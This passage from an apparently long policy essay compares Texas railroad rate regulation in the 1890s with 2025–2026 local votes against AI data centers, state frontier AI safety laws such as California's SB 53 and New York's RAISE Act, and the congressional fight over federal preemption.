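| 1890 | $3,646,422 | $3,148,245 | $498,177 | $900,480 | $402,303 |
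| 1891 | $3,648,642 | $3,093,550 | $555,092 | $900,480 | $345,388 |

The investors estimated that the new rates would cost the railroad more than $200,000 a year. A loss of that size in 1890, the last full year before the rates took effect, would have left the railroad enough to pay only a third of the interest.

Hogg said that railroads had issued "fictitious bonds" that represented no real capital and were "the fruits of crime". If he was right, a railroad's failure to pay interest on those bonds did not show that its rates were too low. But the Supreme Court never considered the evidence. After some testimony, the state's lawyers withdrew their answers and filed a demurrer, a plea that the other side has no legal claim even if its facts are true. They argued that courts had no power to review rates. When they lost that argument, the Court accepted the railroad's account, including its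 claim that the stocks and bonds represented money invested in the line.

Justice David Brewer, who wrote the opinion, inferred that the testimony had convinced the state's lawyers they could not disprove the facts. The Texas attorney general then said the state had given this railroad 3,352,320 acres of land and a 25-year tax exemption, and that farmers were suffering from falling crop prices. Brewer replied that none of this was in the record. He also doubted that falling crop prices could justify rates that left some railroad investors with nothing.

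He also praised the railroad for cutting its own rates by "more than fifty percent" in ten years. By his own figures, the average charge fell 36 percent, from 2.03 cents per ton-mile in 1883 to 1.30 cents in 1891.

On May 26, 1894, the Court unanimously struck down the whole set of rates but let the commission issue new ones. It upheld the state's right to regulate railroads through a commission. It did not decide whether the heavy penalties were constitutional, or whether Texas could make the commission's rates binding in private lawsuits. The encyclopedia entry *Reagan v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co* calls the opinion "grotesque" and says that Brewer exaggerated the harm to property. But Texas had conceded so many facts that it is hard to see how the state could have defended these rates.

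Texas kept the power to set rates, which mattered more than the particular rates it lost. Brewer wrote that judges could not set rates themselves, so the commission could issue slightly higher ones and the railroad would have to sue again. By contrast, the Court's 1897 ruling on the federal act put the burden of suing on shippers.

The commission's later results were modest. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission credits it with fairer rates in remote places that had only one railroad. Average freight charges in Texas fell from 1.403 cents per ton-mile in 1891 to 1.039 cents in 1907, or 26 percent. The International & Great Northern's average had fallen faster before the commission existed, so regulation can't take all the credit. (Prices in general were falling in those earlier years, though, and rising for much of the later period.)

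The commission also had no control over interstate rates and very little money. In 1897 the legislature gave it $5,000 for investigations, and the commission hired three accountants. They found illegal rebates, which led to $67,500 in fines, but several years passed before the legislature provided more money.

The commission outlasted the farmers' movement and took on other industries. Farmers had wanted it to bring prices down, but according to *Railroad Commission* (Prindle 2010), in the 1930s it began to limit how much oil each Texas well could produce, partly to keep prices up.

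### The Populists and public ownership

The Populists wanted the government to own the railroads. The Texas lawsuit supported their case by showing that a regulated railroad still had the money and the motive to fight its regulator. A publicly owned railroad could also charge less than its costs and let taxpayers cover the loss, as the post office sometimes did. Brewer accepted this difference between public and private railroads in his written opinion, but he objected to making one group of investors bear the loss.

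But public ownership was much harder to achieve than a commission. Brewer wrote that a state taking over a railroad would owe the owners its market value. The International & Great Northern would have cost about $25 million to rebuild. Its market value may have been lower, since the company could not pay its debts, but Texas would have had to raise the money before it could change any rates.

In 1892 the Populists won about 1 million votes for president, almost 9 percent of the vote, and 22 electoral votes, but they never won the governorship of Texas. In 1896 they backed the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, and most of their supporters drifted back to the older parties. Delear (2018) blames their defeat on national elites who panicked at their economic demands. In August 1896 Evan Jones, then president of the Texas Alliance, said that one of the parties that had denounced the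 Alliance's demands had now largely endorsed them. The Democrats had endorsed silver money but not public ownership of railroads.

By 1896 the farmers who worked through Hogg had gained more. They had a commission with power over rates inside Texas, and a law that let it control the stocks and bonds railroads issued. The Populists didn't win the commission, which was older than their party. They may have helped to win the later reforms, the stock and bond law and the election of commissioners, because by then Hogg was competing with them for farmers' votes. But Clark and the railroads had also wanted elected commissioners, so the stock and bond law is clearer evidence of pressure from farmers.

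## Local opposition to AI data centers, 2025–2026

In November 2026 Texans elected Clayton Tucker, a rancher who wanted a complete pause on new data centers, as their agriculture commissioner. Tucker comes from Lampasas, where the Farmers' Alliance began (Griscom 2026, *A Young Populist Heats Up the Texas Agriculture Commissioner Race*). The local campaigns against data centers are the closest thing in the AI industry to a farmers' revolt, but farmers in the 1870s needed the railroad and wanted it to charge less, while most opponents of data centers would rather not have one nearby.

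### What a data center needs and what it offers

A data center holds computers, heavy electrical equipment and a cooling system, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). The biggest projects cover thousands of acres. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the first phase of a Google project near Hereford, in the Texas Panhandle, will take 3,700 acres, plus land for a solar and wind farm.

A data center under construction in Harwood, North Dakota, is to draw 280 megawatts. If it ran at that level all year, it would use about 2.45 million megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 230,000 households that each use 10,500 kilowatt-hours. The power company may need new lines and power plants to supply it. Many data centers also use water for cooling.

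Developers often ask for tax relief too. Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First that puts the projected cost near $3.3 billion. Cities can also use tax increment financing, in which a city pays for roads and pipes and recovers the money from the increase in the site's property taxes. Suppose a field pays $20,000 a year in property tax, and a data center built there would pay $5,020,000. If the city borrows $40 million to prepare the site, the extra $5 million a year would repay the debt in eight years, or longer with interest. If the company leaves before then, the city may still owe the rest, much as some towns kept paying for railroad shares that had lost their value.

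In return, a town can expect construction work, some permanent jobs, new infrastructure and eventually more property tax.

On April 7, 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000 where Vantage Data Centers had proposed a campus, chose to require a public vote on tax increment districts of more than $10 million. The measure won 66 percent of the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, had collected the signatures to put it on the ballot. The referendum was apparently the first municipal vote of its kind in the country, according to Katzenberger's *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum* (2026).

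### The votes of November 3, 2026

Seven months later, 41 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all of them as restrictions on construction, but 13 would have allowed or supported data centers, and voters defeated all 13. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election-tracking website Ballotpedia, gives the results by type.

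| Measure | Approved | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | 0 |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | 0 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | 0 |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | 0 |
| Public vote on large projects | 2 | 0 |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | 0 |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | 0 |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood) | 0 | 1 |
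| Advisory vote for data centers | 0 | 7 |
| Rezoning or other permission for a particular site | 0 | 5 |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 0 | 1 |

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Mahoney also writes that every place except Harwood banned data centers or halted all planned ones. That claim is too strong, because nine of the 41 measures were advisory and several others only added conditions.

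These towns were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry about a project, and Ohio alone had 21 of the 41. But polls suggest that opposition is widespread. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that 59 percent of Americans oppose having one built in their own community, well below the 77 percent in the towns that voted.

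Some of the measures that passed do not block data centers outright. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the developer Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus of 11 buildings on city-owned land where General Motors had run an assembly plant until 2008. The group that organized against it, which Ballotpedia identifies as No Janesville Data Center, won a measure requiring a public vote on any project on the site that costs more than $450 million. The developer could therefore still build the campus if voters approved it. The Janesville campaign also shows that people object to data centers on old factory land as well as on farmland.

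### Harwood, the one exception

Harwood has fewer than 1,000 residents and is about ten miles from Fargo. In July 2025 its mayor, Blake Hankey, and the mayor of Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital, a Texas developer. The public learned of the project in August. In September the city council rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use, and construction began. *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 160-acre data center, which could grow to 900 acres, for the software company Oracle.

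Michael Swartz, a software developer who had lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, worried about noise, partly because an elementary school stood within about a mile of the site. He and other residents formed a group called Voices of Harwood. By January 2026 they had drafted a city charter amendment, which they considered stronger than an ordinary local law.

The amendment would have applied to many kinds of large development. Before the city could approve a project, it would have required an independent review of the developer's technical claims, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. It would not have affected the data center already under construction (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

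Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105. Hankey had argued that the reviews would cost too much for such a small city and could affect other businesses. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), the regional chamber of commerce joined a coalition of residents to pay for mailers against the amendment. Swartz also complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome than it was.

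Nobody asked Harwood's voters whether they wanted a data center, and the 280-megawatt project was safe either way, so it is a stretch to say, as some headlines did, that the town voted in favor of data centers. The result does show that fear of red tape can defeat a mild restriction, even in a town with a recent grievance. The vote also came too late to give residents any bargaining power over the first project. Applied Digital told Rogelberg that it holds town halls and other meetings well beyond what the law requires. Even if it did so in Harwood, those meetings could not make up for the weeks in which the mayor had agreed to keep the project confidential.

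### Who organized, and where farmers fit in

The movement consists of local groups, with no equivalent of the Grange's national lodge system. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 groups in 49 states. Their complaints include noise, pollution, water use, power bills and secret negotiations.

Ohio has one of the more organized campaigns. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments against large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. It had less success statewide, where a proposed constitutional ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts did not make the November ballot. The measure needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 to qualify.

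Much of the early organizing was urban. Mahoney traces the national movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over its data center. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, says people he meets while canvassing almost always bring up utility bills and data centers. Opponents of data centers have a broader base than the all-white Farmers' Alliance did, since power bills affect city tenants as well as farmers.

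Farmers have particular reasons to object. Cheyenne Buerger grows cotton, wheat and milo on 6,000 acres of family land in Stamford, Texas, and used to rent more near Haskell. His landlord sold 600 acres to a buyer acquiring land for a Google data center, and Buerger had 60 days to finish his crop and leave. Construction traffic has damaged the roads he uses, and lights from the site shine through his window all night.

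His landlord presumably did well out of the sale. This is an important difference from the railroad fights, in which landowning and tenant farmers both wanted cheaper freight. A data center can enrich the landowner who sells and hurt the tenant who farmed there and neighbors who sell nothing. Some farmers aren't worried. Chris Grotegut, a rancher in Hereford, thinks Google will protect the local water because the company will depend on it too.

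The loss of farmland is serious for people like Buerger but small for Texas as a whole. Three of the largest planned projects would together use at least 16,000 acres, while the state has 126 million acres of farmland. Between 2017 and 2022, Texas converted more than 1.8 million acres of farmland to other uses, over a hundred times those 16,000 acres.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

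Other leaders of the Texas Farmers Union, where Tucker is secretary, urged him to run, according to the farming publication Ambrook. He traveled to community meetings around the state and often met the Republican incumbent, Sid Miller, who also opposed data centers on farmland. Both agreed to speak at a forum run by Matagorda County Against Data Centers. Miller told The Texas Tribune that he had accepted before he knew Tucker would be there.

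Miller spent much of his campaign warning about data centers but lost the Republican primary in March to Nate Sheets, a businessman. Tucker then beat Sheets in November and became the first Democrat to win the office in nearly 40 years. But Democrats also won the Texas governorship and a U.S. Senate seat that night, so it is hard to tell how much data centers contributed to his victory. Sheets was also not a strong supporter of the industry. He wanted its companies to pay into funds for land and water, while Tucker wanted to stop construction until the state had rules.

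Other winners made similar promises. James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine, both elected governor, have called for a pause or moratorium. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Ruddock, who reports most of these results, cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

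Four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data center, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026).

Georgia's most useful result may have come in the elections for its Public Service Commission, which resembles the body that replaced Illinois's railroad commission in 1913. Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025, after campaigns about how data centers affect power bills, and a third in November 2026. That gave them their first majority on the commission since 1996 and a say over what data centers pay for electricity.

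Leading the Future, an industry political fund whose major donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also spent millions of dollars on the election, in races across the country. Ruddock thinks the spending achieved little.

### The industry's replies

Developers say that data centers bring jobs, and Applied Digital cited job creation as a benefit of its data center in Harwood. But construction jobs end when the building is finished, and a finished data center is mostly machines. Sheets, a candidate who was not against data centers, said they don't really provide jobs and should contribute money instead. That is his opinion rather than a measurement, but he had no obvious reason to belittle the industry.

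**Tax revenue** is a stronger argument for data centers, but its strength depends on the terms of the deal. A county may collect a lot of property tax from a building full of expensive equipment while the state gives up sales tax on that equipment. A city that uses tax increment financing has to wait for most of its share. The measure in Perry, Ohio, requires financial guarantees from developers in case the promised revenue never arrives.

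Companies respond to concerns about water by pointing to closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly. Robert Mace, who directs the Meadows Center for Water and the Environment in Texas, told The Texas Tribune that most of the plans he had seen used such systems. They address much of the complaint about cooling, though they often need more electricity. Mace does not expect a new data center to make a neighbor's well run dry. He worries that an aquifer that might have supported irrigation for 30 more years could last only 25, though he offered those numbers as an illustration. Farmers already pump the overwhelming majority of the water that Texas takes from the Ogallala Aquifer.

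A company that needs only a little water can afford to keep pumping long after irrigation has become too expensive, so Grotegut's argument that Google needs the water too is less reassuring than it sounds. Local officials in Texas can do little to limit pumping, because groundwater districts must grant well permits and cannot order landowners to stop.

The last reply, that data centers will **pay for their own power**, could mean that they will pay for the electricity they use or that they will pay the full cost of supplying it. A company can pay for all its electricity and still leave other customers with part of the supply cost. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on equipment for one data center and plans to recover $20 million a year from it for 15 years, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after five years, it has paid $100 million. Unless someone else can use the equipment,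 the utility's remaining customers or its shareholders have to cover the other $200 million. If 100,000 households covered all of it, each would pay $2,000.

This is the fixed-cost problem that made railroad rates hard to judge. A regulator can address it with a tariff (a set of prices and terms for one class of customer) that makes a data center pay for the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less or leaves. In Ohio, the power company AEP has a data center tariff, which the Ohio State University Farm Office lists among the state's current legal disputes. A company can also build its own power supply, as Google plans to do in Hereford, but a solar and wind farm takes still more land.

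Even some business groups accept that residents have a case. In the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), an association official opposes a statewide ban but says that "frustration like this does not come out of nowhere".

### Cancelled, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Opposition blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Cancellations then doubled in the third quarter, stopping $64 billion in planned investment, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

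Adding these figures together would exaggerate the damage to the industry. The first two include delays, so a project that stalls in March and goes ahead in October still counts. A project delayed in one quarter and cancelled in another could count twice. A developer who loses in one town can also apply in the next, so a local defeat may not reduce the total number of data centers.

Local opposition clearly stopped some projects at their proposed sites. In October 2024 the town of Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its list of permitted land uses, which ended a $1.5 billion proposal by Diode Ventures, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). It is unknown how many developers then built elsewhere. Tucker has said that data centers come to Texas after other states kick them out, according to the student newspaper Brookhaven Courier. Texas has 335 data centers in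 operation and at least 248 more planned, but its cheap, flat land would attract developers even if no other state had refused them.

A data center can be built elsewhere more easily than a railroad could. A railroad had to reach Gridley, Illinois, to carry grain from there, but a data center in North Dakota can serve customers almost anywhere. Applied Digital chose Harwood for its cool climate, access to energy and friendly business rules, which other places also offer. A single town can therefore protect itself without much affecting the industry.

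Statewide rules are harder to avoid. MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, reports that Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul later launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) finds that governments increasingly act before any developer has applied, which gives them time to write rules while they can still refuse projects.

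### What local pressure can reach

Towns and counties can decide where a data center goes and on what terms. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Cities can refuse tax breaks or demand guarantees, states can end exemptions, and utility commissions can set tariffs that protect other customers. These powers cover most of what residents complain about.

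Local data center rules do not cover the AI models themselves. A zoning board can limit a building's noise, but it has no authority over how a company trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities or prices it. Granville, Ohio, voted to ban data centers, but its residents can still use a chatbot that runs on computers in Texas. A limit on megawatts also affects computing other than AI, since data centers run social media and streaming television too.

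Local bans on data centers could still affect AI indirectly if there were enough of them. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that limits on construction could substantially reduce the industry's capacity. Scarcer computing power would probably raise the cost of AI and slow the training of new models. But this would affect careful and careless developers alike, and the largest companies could most easily afford the higher cost.

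## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

Towns can refuse data centers but can't regulate the AI models that run in them. Some states have begun to regulate the models, and their laws are the closest AI equivalent of the Granger laws because the states acted while Congress was still debating. But the Granger laws capped prices, while California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't limit prices and mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

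### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

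A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model causes in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The developer must summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

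California doesn't set a minimum standard for these frameworks, but it can fine a company for breaking its own. The Interstate Commerce Act likewise held railroads to their posted rates, but it required them to announce increases in advance. An AI developer can weaken its framework first and publish the change, with its reasons, up to 30 days later.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that an earlier version would have barred companies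 from releasing models that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. The amended text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), has no such ban and copies much of California's law word for word.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
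| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years |

A $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and much less for the biggest ones. Only the state can sue a company for breaking the safety rules, whereas Wisconsin's Potter Law let any overcharged shipper recover three times the excess. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version of New York's law also dropped outside audits. The law may still grow stronger, because it creates an office that can add reporting requirements and bill the companies it oversees for its costs.

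The campaign for California's law looked little like the Grange's. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and its supporters included labor organizations, AI safety groups and Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other business groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature changed it.

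### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act tried to regulate systems that help make "consequential" decisions about people's housing, jobs, health care and education. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that developers would have had to document their systems, assess them for bias and take "reasonable" care to prevent discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law, by contrast, usually applies only after someone has been harmed, and mainly to the employer or landlord. A rejected applicant is in much the same position as the farmer with one carload of wheat, because the company holds the information needed to prove the case.

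Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act with reservations, and lawmakers later delayed it until June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the U.S. Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

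The lawsuits may have hastened this retreat, but Polis had wanted changes before anyone sued. Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had each tried their railroad rate laws for at least a year before giving them up. Colorado replaced its AI act before it took effect, so nobody can check either side's predictions against results.

Other states have kept passing AI legislation. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the tech industry's objections. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill in the spring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people.

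States can also use laws they already have. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the attorneys general accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. These suits matter for the preemption fight because most of the recent proposals would leave such general laws alone.

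### The moratorium and its 99–1 defeat

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI for ten years, without putting federal rules in place of those laws. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how senators tried to save the provision by calling it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting laws that did not single out AI, and tying it to new federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

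The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws makes opposition to it look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Some senators were probably reacting to a result they could already see, like the House Republicans who voted for the Interstate Commerce Act days after trying to block it. The earlier search for a compromise is better evidence of how many senators wanted some limit on state laws.

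Republicans tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill. Bullock thought the attempt would probably fail, and it did. He also pointed out that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, so supporters of preemption would have to offer some federal regulation in return.

### Executive action

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

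Butler is right that the order did not cancel any state law. But a president can ask courts to strike down state laws and, within limits that Congress sets, attach conditions to federal money. Either step can pressure even a state that expects to win in court, because a lawsuit costs money and a small state may need the federal money.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed another route to preemption in a draft policy statement, which described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced the act by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Courts recognize implied preemption when, for example, a company cannot obey both a state law and a federal law. But the state law must conflict with federal law, and a policy statement doesn't create federal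 law. EPIC told the FTC that the agency lacked the authority to preempt state laws.

The Justice Department has also supported a company's own lawsuit, filing a statement in August in xAI's case against Minnesota's nudification ban, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The railroads and their investors had no federal department on their side when they fought the states in the Granger cases. As of late November 2026, it was unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

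### From a ceiling to a floor

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. Their June draft paired federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

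In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would also give a federal agency new powers over frontier developers. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the preemption matches the subjects the federal law would cover.

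Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A week later, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Like the Granger states, these officials wanted federal help but did not necessarily want to give up their own powers.

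After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan changed the bill. Her November 19 summary calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The new House meets in January 2027. Until Congress passes a law, the state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down.

### What the Commerce Clause still forbids

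A company with no federal law to rely on can still argue that a state AI law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, or raise other objections such as the right to free speech. The Supreme Court applied the dormant Commerce Clause against Illinois in *Wabash* in 1886, but it has since changed what the doctrine covers.

Courts now use the dormant Commerce Clause mainly against states that favor their own businesses over outside competitors. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state instead of at its existing facility 31 miles away in California. Complying would have required a new $200,000 plant, and the state's main benefit was a better reputation for Arizona melons.

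Companies also used to argue that a state could not pass a law whose practical effect was to control business outside its borders. This would have been the obvious argument for an AI developer that sells one model nationwide, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it much weaker.

In *Ross*, pork producers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very tight confinement. California imports nearly all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers said it was impractical to raise separate animals for California because one pig's meat goes to many buyers. But all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "many (maybe most) state laws" have such effects.

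The producers lost by five votes to four, although five of the nine justices accepted that the burden they claimed was substantial. Four justices in the majority thought the producers had not described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought they had, but did not believe a court could weigh that burden against the law's moral benefits. The other four justices also considered the claimed burden substantial and would have let the case continue.

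An AI company could try to use that opening by arguing that judges can compare the cost of a safety rule with the accidents it prevents more easily than they can weigh the price of pork against cruelty to pigs. But California's law would be a poor target for this argument. It applies to developers everywhere, and several of the largest are based in the state. The legislature also found that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a duty they were largely meeting is hard to call clearly excessive.

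### Why a model is not a carload

The price in *Wabash* covered a single trip through several states, so two states could have required different prices, and the railroad could not have charged both.

A state AI law usually applies because a company develops, sells or runs a model in that state. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly there. A company that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It can also publish the same safety framework in both states, if the framework covers everything each requires.

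Rules about how a company builds a model could be more open to legal challenge. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck traveling between the two states would have had to change its mudguards on the way. If one state required a model to answer a certain kind of question and another prohibited it from doing so, a developer might adjust the answers by location, but it could not cheaply train a separate model for each state. Contradictory training rules could therefore be vulnerable even after *Ross*, while disclosure rules are much easier to defend.

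### A patchwork, or one state ruling the rest

The tech industry's main policy argument is that fifty sets of state rules would slow AI. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a result that depends on CCIA's assumptions.

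The number of state AI laws is a poor measure of the burden they impose. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-made child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and sixteen set up bodies to study AI.

The cost of complying with state AI laws depends heavily on whether companies can reuse the same work. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spends $2 million on a safety framework for its first state and $100,000 adapting it for each of the other 49. The total is $6.9 million, or 1.4 percent of a year's revenue. If every state required its own $2 million set of tests, the total would be $100 million, or 20 percent. The current laws look more like the first case, because New York copied California.

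Copying between states strengthens the separate objection that one large state can end up governing the rest. Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states. A developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for Californians and a weaker one for everyone else, so people in Ohio live with a rule that their legislators never passed. The same problem arose when Wisconsin cut the income of bondholders who could not vote there. Ohioans probably gain some information from California's law and lose little, but a costly rule on training would be harder to justify to them.

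Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress has good reason to override an outlier state only when its rule is both flawed and likely to become the national standard. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, although most experts saw no added risk. About half the states were considering similar rules. Congress replaced state labeling rules with a weaker federal standard in 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law took effect. Colorado's AI Act arguably had flaws too, but no other state had followed it by September 2025.

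### Why states often go first

States have often regulated a new technology first and pushed Congress to act later. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers resisted any national rule at first, but asked for one after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that preemption tends to come after conflicting laws have started to multiply but before they become entrenched.

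They also find that Congress rarely takes a power away from the states without putting a federal rule in its place. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can forbid states to legislate only as part of a federal scheme that regulates private businesses or people.

In 1978 Congress loosened federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". Bullock accepts that this kind of preemption can be wise, but notes that the airline law left states free to deal with lost luggage and airport zoning, among other things. The 2025 moratorium would have covered nearly everything states do about AI, before anyone could know which problems would be local. He proposes that Congress preempt narrow groups of state laws, one at a time, as it writes federal rules on the same subjects.

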